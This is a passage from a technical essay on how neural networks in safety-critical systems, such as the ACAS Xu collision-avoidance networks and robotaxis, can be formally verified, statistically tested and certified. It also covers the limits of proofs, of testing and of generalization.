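There is also good reason to think that no prover will ever be fast on all networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must determine whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". It turns any such puzzle into a ReLU network whose output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A prover that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and no one has found a method that is, despite decades of work.

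This result concerns the worst case. The networks that engineers train are not built to encode logic problems, and tight bounds often determine whether most of their ReLUs are active or inactive without any case splitting. Researchers have also tried to shorten proofs by first working out what the parts of a network do.

### From hand-written rules to 45 networks

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern a real version of the collision box. Large commercial aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the logic of the current generation, TCAS II, by hand.

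The TCAS II logic had a flaw. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet, both carrying TCAS II, collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but an air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend, and they did. TCAS II could reverse an advisory partway through an encounter, but not when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. The next version, 7.1, checks whether an aircraft is following its advisory and can reverse the advisories if it isn't. Like the 40-second rule in the five-line tree, the old logic was readable, but its designers had specified the wrong behavior.

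The successor, ACAS X, depends much less on rules of thumb. Engineers model how aircraft move and assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculates a score for every advisory in every situation, and the onboard system looks up the best one. Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal advisories are clear of conflict and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

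The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware. A team including Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote *Reluplex*, therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. In a later prototype, 45 small networks could replace the table using less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

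This network was the last step in a process that people understood quite well. They could compare the network with a table, and the table with a model of flight. Engineers had already tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But Katz and colleagues argued that simulation could not rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points, because a network produces an output at every point in a continuous space.

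### Reluplex

Reluplex is short for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex algorithm is a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It starts from values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one by one. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two numbers, its total input and its output. It temporarily allows pairs that don't satisfy the ReLU function and corrects them as it runs.

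To prove a property, the user gives Reluplex the network, the range of inputs and the opposite of the property. If Reluplex finds values that satisfy all three, they include an input that violates the property. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after trying to repair it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

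They first compared it with existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the general-purpose solvers answered none, two answered two each, and a commercial optimiser answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then tried ten more demanding properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
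| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
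| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
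| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Of the 171 questions, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a violation and 5 without an answer. Some of the proofs were slow, with property 6 taking about 50 hours for one network.

The violation of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found an encounter in which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

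There were 35 violations of property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may go on preferring turns. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, and so concluded that the requirement was wrong. Perhaps they were right, but a prover could not have made that decision, because it only checks whether a network meets a given requirement.

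The proofs are also narrower than their one-line descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly head-on, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they close the distance in less than a second. Katz and colleagues therefore proved that the networks will not advise "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are less than a second from passing or hitting each other. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe in general, and the proof doesn't apply to an intruder 1,900 feet away.

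Still, within its range the proof is stronger than any test, because it covers every combination of the five inputs and does not depend on how often each one occurs. If real intruders differ from the simulated ones but stay within the range, the proof holds.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input could change the advice. They picked five arbitrary points and checked, for five sizes of change, whether the best advisory stayed the same if every input moved by up to that amount. Three of the points were stable at every size tested, up to 0.1. At one of the others, Reluplex found a change of no more than 0.05 that altered the advice, but proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. The researchers could prove global robustness, which covers every point, only for small networks, because the proof requires two copies of the network side by side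 and the search is no longer limited to a small region.

### What provers could do by 2025

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared provers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, each a set of networks and properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with straight lines, as in the −0.5 example above, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It runs on graphics chips, which can handle many cases at once.

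The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, were among the smaller ones. The organisers set 186 questions about them and allowed 116 seconds for each, although the original attempts had taken from seconds to days. Collins Aerospace contributed networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate an aircraft part's remaining working life. One type of requirement was that the estimate should change in the right direction when the sensor readings shift. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Questions about it covered changes to as little as one pixel and as many as all 150,528 input values. Fewer than half of the participants voted to include it in the main track.

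The best tool on each benchmark in the competition gets 100 points, even if it leaves most of the questions unanswered, and the others get points in proportion. The share of questions solved would also be hard to interpret, since it depends on how the questions were chosen. For the benchmark on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, the proposers removed every image that a basic method could already verify. They also kept about 18% of questions with known counterexamples, to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof.

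VNN-COMP scheduled its seventh edition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

Dolcetti and colleagues criticize research for concentrating on simple networks, when large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 has. They also point out that a proof, however much computing it takes, has to be done only once for each version of the model. A week of computing is little for a frozen network that will fly for twenty years, but a manufacturer that updates its model every month would have to repeat it with each update.

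### Networks that steer

A proof about one piece of advice doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because the aircraft keeps moving and the network keeps giving new advice based on the new position. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own work.

To prove that an aircraft controlled by a network won't crash, a prover has to account for every possible flight. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and works out all the actions the network could take from them. It then uses the equations of motion to work out where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats the process. Each round overestimates the set slightly, as interval arithmetic did, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. After enough rounds, the set can become so large that it includes crashes that would never happen.

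*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's results from a friendly competition on such problems. Four tools tried 12 benchmarks, including a quadrotor, a car that keeps its distance and a spacecraft docking with another. The networks had at most a thousand units. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though one tool had become much faster.

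One of the benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots on climbing and descending. It uses nine networks of 100 units each. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, already descending towards it, and has to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The table shows the results for four starting rates of descent, depending on how hard the pilot responds.

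| Descent at the start (feet per second) | Pilot responds with middling force | Pilot responds as badly as the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

No advice could have prevented the violation in the bottom row, so it is not a failure of the networks. Under the benchmark's equations, an aircraft 131 feet above the intruder and descending at 28.5 feet per second will be only about 95 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot immediately pulls up with the greatest force the model allows.

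The requirement is also flawed. Sasaki and colleagues define a near collision as the aircraft being within 100 feet vertically *and* 500 feet horizontally, but the formula that the tools checked covers only height. The intruder starts 25 seconds away, so throughout the ten seconds it is at least 15 seconds from crossing the aircraft's path. The proof results are correct for this formula, but a "violation" means only that the aircraft reached the intruder's height too early, which may or may not be dangerous.

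Other benchmarks show how fragile such proofs can be. One tool proved that the quadrotor's controller works, in 33 seconds. Another needed almost an hour. A third failed, although its simulations looked fine, and could prove the result only for a set of starting positions and speeds a hundred times narrower in each direction. No tool has yet solved the spacecraft problem, because its speed limit depends on distance through a formula that isn't linear. (The collision tree would raise a similar difficulty. Its 40-second rule becomes linear if written as "distance greater than 40 times closing speed", but predicting the future height gap requires multiplying and dividing inputs.)

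Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. One of the tools took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of nearby situations. However, Dolcetti and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training drastically reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Proofs about ordinary programs

Tools that verify conventional software also leave questions undecided, so it would be unfair to compare these results with an ideal in which such tools routinely prove programs correct. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests these tools on programs that people write. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček report that 61 tools for C and 11 for Java took part. The tools were tested on 36,402 questions about C programs and 1,731 about Java programs,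 some of them drawn from real device drivers and utilities.

Ordinary programs are harder to verify than trained networks in one respect. One of the six properties that SV-COMP checks for C programs is whether a program always finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this for every program. A ReLU network always finishes because it has a fixed number of steps. A complete prover will also eventually reach an answer about the network, though this may take longer than anyone can wait.

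The other properties are mostly general ones that any program should have, such as never reading memory it doesn't own or never letting an integer overflow. Checking them doesn't require knowing what the program is for. The short loop that runs the collision network could pass all these checks with random weights, so someone has to write requirements about collisions to learn anything useful about the network.

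Conventional software verification is ahead of neural network verification in checking its proofs. A tool in SV-COMP is generally expected to supply a "witness", a record of its reasoning or of the failure it found, which separate programs can examine. The 2026 competition analysed 229,118 witnesses. VNN-COMP can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input. It has no comparable check on a claim that a property holds, though another tool may find a counterexample. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a right one, but a mistake they share could go unnoticed.

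Such mistakes can happen, partly because computers round numbers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. After every 5,000 steps it measured the accumulated error and restored its equations if the error was above one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence without guaranteeing a correct answer. Rounding also affects the network in the aircraft, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not cover an input on the border between two advisories, where a tiny rounding difference could change the output. Some newer tools account for rounding, but one competitor in 2025 samples inputs and may report that a property holds without having proved it, and another offers statistical guarantees for networks too large for its exact method.

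Two of the 2025 benchmarks exist mainly to catch faulty provers. In one, the proposers made every property false by hiding hard-to-find counterexamples in the network, so a tool that reports a proof of any of these properties probably has a bug.

### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

The proofs described so far work only if someone can write the requirement as a formula. That was possible for ACAS Xu because each input has a clear meaning. For example, "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a range for one number.

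A camera network receives perhaps 150,000 numbers, each the brightness of one colour at one point. A prover could in principle show that the network brakes for every image in a set defined by inequalities on those numbers, but nobody can write inequalities that pick out the images containing a pedestrian. If engineers could write them, the car could use them to detect pedestrians and would not need the network.

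The usual substitute is local robustness. The tester picks a photograph, such as one of a pedestrian, and tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit. In one VNN-COMP benchmark of small photographs, each pixel may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale of 256 levels. The tester repeats this for other photographs, 100 per network in that benchmark.

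These proofs are valid, but they provide little assurance that a network will recognize pedestrians. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by far more than 1/255, so the proof for one frame of video may not cover the next. A network's answer can also be provably stable around an image that it misclassifies, and the two networks in that benchmark classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary images correctly. Robustness proofs do rule out an attacker fooling the network by invisibly altering the photograph they cover.

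Another of the 2025 benchmarks takes a more ambitious approach, using a second network to generate the camera images. This network produces images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, the distance and four that control the surroundings. The prover treats this generator and the network that estimates distance from its images as one large network. The requirement can then be an ordinary range again. If the true distance is within a given interval, the estimate must be within a slightly wider one. A proof covers every image the generator can produce for those inputs.

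This makes the specification possible to write, but it moves the difficulty to the generator, which is itself a trained model. If the generator never learned to produce images of a vehicle at night with one headlight, or a person pushing a bicycle, the proof doesn't cover them. No prover can determine from the weights whether the generator's images include everything a camera will see, because that also depends on what appears on the road.

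## How much testing can establish

Nobody can write a formula that defines what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers have to estimate how often a camera network misses pedestrians by testing it on examples and counting the misses. The same arithmetic applies to a neural network and to the five-line tree. It assumes that the system does not change, that the tests are independent of each other, and that they are a random sample of the situations in which the system will be used.

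### From clean tests to a failure rate

A system that fails on a share *p* of cases passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it fails 1% of the time, it will pass 100 tests without an error 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are poor evidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. It would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time.

A system with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate for which this probability is below 5%, and call the highest remaining rate the 95% confidence bound. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three". If a system gets 1,000 cases out of 1,000 right, testers still cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at this confidence level.

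If the system makes some errors, the calculation gives a range for its error rate. An accuracy of 98% on 5,000 cases means 100 errors. Another 5,000 cases from the same source would give a slightly different number. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, which here is 10. Allowing twice that in each direction gives 80 to 120 errors, or an error rate of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. The same method gives a range of about 2.5% to 3.1% for the collision network, which made 420 mistakes in 15,000 encounters. Four times as many tests would halve the width of the range.

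The range widens quickly as the group of cases gets smaller. If only 20 of the test encounters involved a helicopter turning at night, and the network was right in all 20, it could still be wrong in 14% of such encounters.

It is easy to overlook whether tests are independent. A 33-second video at 30 frames a second has about a thousand frames, but they may all show one pedestrian at one crossing. If the network recognises her in the first frame, it will probably recognise her in the rest, so the thousand frames provide little more evidence than one test.

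### A billion hours

The best-known requirement for civil aircraft allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even a system that just meets this strict limit has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

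By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a system fails less than once per billion hours. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or 10,000 copies running day and night about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They wrote about ordinary programs, which they treated as black boxes.

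Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and found that the program would be good enough after 23 fixes. But testers would wait about 340,000 years to see the 23rd bug. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

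The other way is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that part of the reason is that some inputs are hard, so different programmers are likely to make mistakes on the same ones. Two neural networks trained on the same simulated encounters would have the same problem, since both would have seen too few examples of the same rare encounters.

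Testing cannot establish how often two versions fail together either, because such failures are rare. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini treated the question as one about degrees of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should put the chance that it runs for another 1,000 without one at 50:50. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, she has to watch a billion. If she can watch only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million, she must have put the odds at nearly even before the test began, so the test will hardly have changed her mind.

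Computers have become much faster since then, and engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that this had moved the limits. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set none, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

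### What hand-written software has instead

Aircraft nevertheless fly with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. The aviation standard of the time set no numerical target for the probability of remaining software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate it with enough confidence. It asked instead for evidence about how the developers had built the software, such as traceability, review and structural coverage. In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini described this as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can demonstrate that rate.

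They doubted that a good development process could fill the gap. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten turned out to be reliable enough, someone with no prior opinion would put the probability that the eleventh will be reliable enough at 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be. This assumes that the eleventh product is much like the others, and nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software.

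Software certified under the DO-178 standards has still had a good record in service. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a claim from 2011 that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in such software. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 do not strictly contradict this claim, because the flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's noses down did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong.

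Testing cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours for a neural network, or for the software already flying. A trained model is, if anything, easier to test, since it can process millions of labelled examples in an afternoon. But it lacks the evidence that comes from reading code. A reviewer who traces each line of the five-line tree and finds nothing wrong has some reason to think that the program contains no coding errors at all. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice is evidence that software may be perfect, but is little evidence of how often an imperfect program fails.

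That argument cannot be made for most trained models. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of machine-learned models are too easy to find to suppose that a perfect one exists for a real task. The collision network gets about 2.8% of its test encounters wrong, so documentation of its training cannot support a claim that it is free of errors. The case for its safety has to rest on how often it fails and on what else would keep a failure from causing an accident.

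Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability needed. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible for a reactor shutdown system and easy for a neural network. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers should calculate such figures where they can, because people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

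### Driving to a conclusion

Cars are easier to test than aircraft because people crash them so often. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no worse than human drivers. The answer is 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article for engineers. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

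One death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting an upper limit on it. To measure it to within 20%, testers need to see about 96 deaths, because the standard deviation of a count of 96 is about 10, and twice that is about 20% of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

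A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars, and correctly calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is a product already in use, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before releasing its cars. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) pointed out that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout.

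Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven nearly the distance in question. Its figures for five metropolitan areas through June 2026 add up to about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But its headline results don't include a separate comparison for deaths. They combine deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common and so much easier to measure.

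Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Chance alone could produce a count of three from a true average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, so if the human figure is exact, the real reduction lies between about 85% and 99%. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the reported reduction is 82%, or 357 fewer. That implies about 78 crashes against an expected 435, and these larger counts narrow the range to between 78% and 86%.

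These results are impressive, and chance cannot explain them. Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, which avoids arguments about blame. An earlier company analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, sorted the crashes into 11 types and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

One objection to the comparison, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark is for surface streets, so the result is weak evidence about safety on a rural highway in snow. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober professional gains less than 95%. Waymo does the analysis itself, although Quartz notes that the research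 has been peer reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to the federal authorities.

The data on deaths are still limited. Even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of showing that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Showing that they kill 95% fewer would take about 5.5 billion miles without a death.

### School buses and software updates

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software because the cars had been driving past stopped school buses. School district officials in Austin, Texas, had reported the incidents. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may run across the road.

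The crash figures could not have revealed this problem, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to them. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, there would be a 90% chance that no child had been hurt after 100 such passes. People found the fault because they had a rule to check the cars against, much as the six tests written from the requirements would find the collision network that ignored level aircraft. Counting violations also gives results much sooner than counting injuries, since violations are more frequent.

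The remedy for the recall was new software, and on the strictest view the miles driven with the old version prove nothing about the new one. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) describes an annex to IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, that allows engineers to count past use as evidence of reliability, but only for exactly the same software. The reason, which Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993, is that a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault may be.

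Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles. If the company replaced its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Average human drivers would have between three and four serious crashes over that distance. A version that had none would have just enough evidence, by the rule of three, to show that it was better than the human average, but not 95% better. It would have almost no evidence on deaths, because 17 million miles without a death are compatible with a death rate 16 times the human one.

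Discarding all earlier evidence at each update would be excessive. Most updates change only part of the system, and engineers can replay millions of recorded situations to see where the new version behaves differently. A crash rate that has stayed low through many updates is also evidence about how well the company makes them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. After 30 updates with no deterioration, and no other information, the chance that the next one makes things worse is about 1 in 32, which is reassuring about a typical update but far higher than one in a billion.

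### Prediction sets

A failure rate describes a whole population of cases. Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to each output by letting the model return more than one answer when it is unsure.

Suppose the collision network gives a probability for "alert" and a probability for "silent", and the engineer keeps 999 labelled encounters out of training. For each one, she records the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the tenth lowest of these numbers is 0.2, the system will return every answer to which the network gives at least 0.2. When the network gives 0.9 to "alert" and 0.1 to "silent", the system returns only "alert". When it gives 0.7 and 0.3, the system returns both, which means it can't rule out either.

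The set of answers will include the correct one at least 99% of the time. If the new encounter and the other 999 all came from the same source, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It falls below the cutoff only if it holds one of the ten lowest places, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. The argument does not depend on how the network works or whether its probabilities are accurate, though a poor network will return "both" more often.

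The 99% is an average over all encounters. In the earlier example, 500 of the 15,000 test encounters involved a sharp turn. If the system misses the correct answer in 1% of all encounters, that makes 150 misses, and all of them could be in sharp turns. The system would then be wrong in 30% of the sharp turns and still meet the guarantee. The engineer could set a separate cutoff for turns, but she would need enough labelled turns.

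As with tests that find no failures, the number of examples limits the guarantee this method can give. With 999 labelled examples, the strictest guarantee that still lets the method rule out any answers is 99.9%. A guarantee of at most one miss in a billion would take about a billion labelled examples. When the method returns both answers, the pilot still has to decide what to do.

### Two proposals for certificates

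In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) study moving machines, such as a drone that must stay inside a permitted zone. They assume nobody knows the equations of motion or the disturbances, such as wind. The tester can only put the system in a randomly chosen state and see where it is one step later.

A computer uses these samples to search for a "barrier", a function that is negative everywhere outside the safe zone and at least zero inside it. The barrier's value must not fall too steeply from one step to the next. If it is 10 now, for instance, it might have to be at least 9 after the next step. A system that obeys this condition can never leave the zone, because the value can shrink but cannot turn negative. The computer can check the condition only on the samples, so the guarantee is statistical, or "probably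 approximately correct" (PAC). For example, it might be that, with high confidence, the system has at least a 99% chance of still being in the zone after one step from at least 99% of the states in it.

A more flexible barrier needs more samples because it can fit them by accident. By the formula that Wu and colleagues use, a barrier with ten adjustable coefficients would need roughly 260,000 samples to give those two 99% figures with 95% confidence, which is feasible in a simulator. But the guarantee covers a single step, and a 99% chance of staying inside at each step leaves only a 37% chance of staying inside for 100 steps. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the check as the system moves, and they accept that no method can guarantee every path of a system about which so little is known. The drone may also visit the dangerous 1% of states often.

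In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and lists the variations the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then uses a tool called RoMA to show that the network meets the limit. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these confidence values follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

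Separating the two steps is sensible, because what failure rate a society should accept is not an engineering question. The test is also easy to repeat and needs no access to the weights, so a developer could rerun it after every update. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material change.

The difficulty with Levy and Perl's procedure is the failure rate they choose. Their worked example, an emergency braking system, uses the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, and they report no measured result for it. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true one, and note that developers can use it to work out the sample size in advance. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million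 images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative. Simply counting failures would require far fewer images, 4.6 billion without an error, but these would have to be independent photographs of pedestrians. A car also processes many frames in each hour of driving, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours would probably require an even lower error rate per image.

The bell curve lets a few thousand samples yield a probability of one in a billion by assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the last sample. Butler and Finelli rejected the same kind of extrapolation for bug counts. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks and took under 16 minutes where exact counting took hours. An error of 1% is ten million times larger than one in a billion, though it is small enough for many other purposes.

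RoMA also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in twenty could still get an excellent score on the other nineteen, so the developer would need an ordinary accuracy test as well.

Levy and Perl state that a certificate covers only the variations the authority chose, and that it lapses if road conditions move outside them. For that case they propose a monitor in the car that detects, for example, extreme weather and brings the vehicle to a safe stop, though the monitor would also need testing.

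## Whether measured accuracy holds up in use

Engineers can rarely test a system on a random sample of the cases it will handle in use. A hospital buys a model that its developer tested on other hospitals' patients, or a car drives in snow after a year of testing in the desert. Engineers call this difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use distribution shift. The loss of accuracy varies from case to case, and sometimes there is none.

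### Perfect scores on random labels

Accuracy on the training set doesn't show how well a network will do on new data, because a large enough network can score 100% on training examples with random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with one picked at random. A network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on these labels, reached 100% on the training photographs and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training photographs, but it got about 86% of new ones right. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels.

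Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs each. The first *d* weights map each example to a different point on a line. Each of *n* ReLUs then gets an offset that makes it switch on just before one of those points. The engineer sets the output weights from left to right, choosing each one so that the corresponding example gets the right label. Each choice leaves the earlier outputs unchanged, because the new ReLU is zero at those points.

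Memorising random labels for the 70,000 training encounters in the collision example takes 140,004 parameters. The alert network has 369 and could not do this, so a high training score would be evidence that it had learned more than the individual examples, whereas it would be very little evidence of that for a network with more parameters than examples.

A perfect training score isn't a sign of a bad model either. The network trained on the true labels fitted its training photographs perfectly and still did well on new ones, although traditional statistical advice treats a perfect fit as a warning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the reason for this as a puzzle.

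### A second test built like the first

Accuracy is usually measured on held-out data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested how well that accuracy holds up on new test sets. They collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet's makers had used, choosing images uploaded in a similar period. They hired labellers through the same online marketplace and gave them the original instructions. This produced 10,000 new ImageNet test images, and a similar procedure produced 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then ran about a decade's worth of published models on both the old and the new tests.

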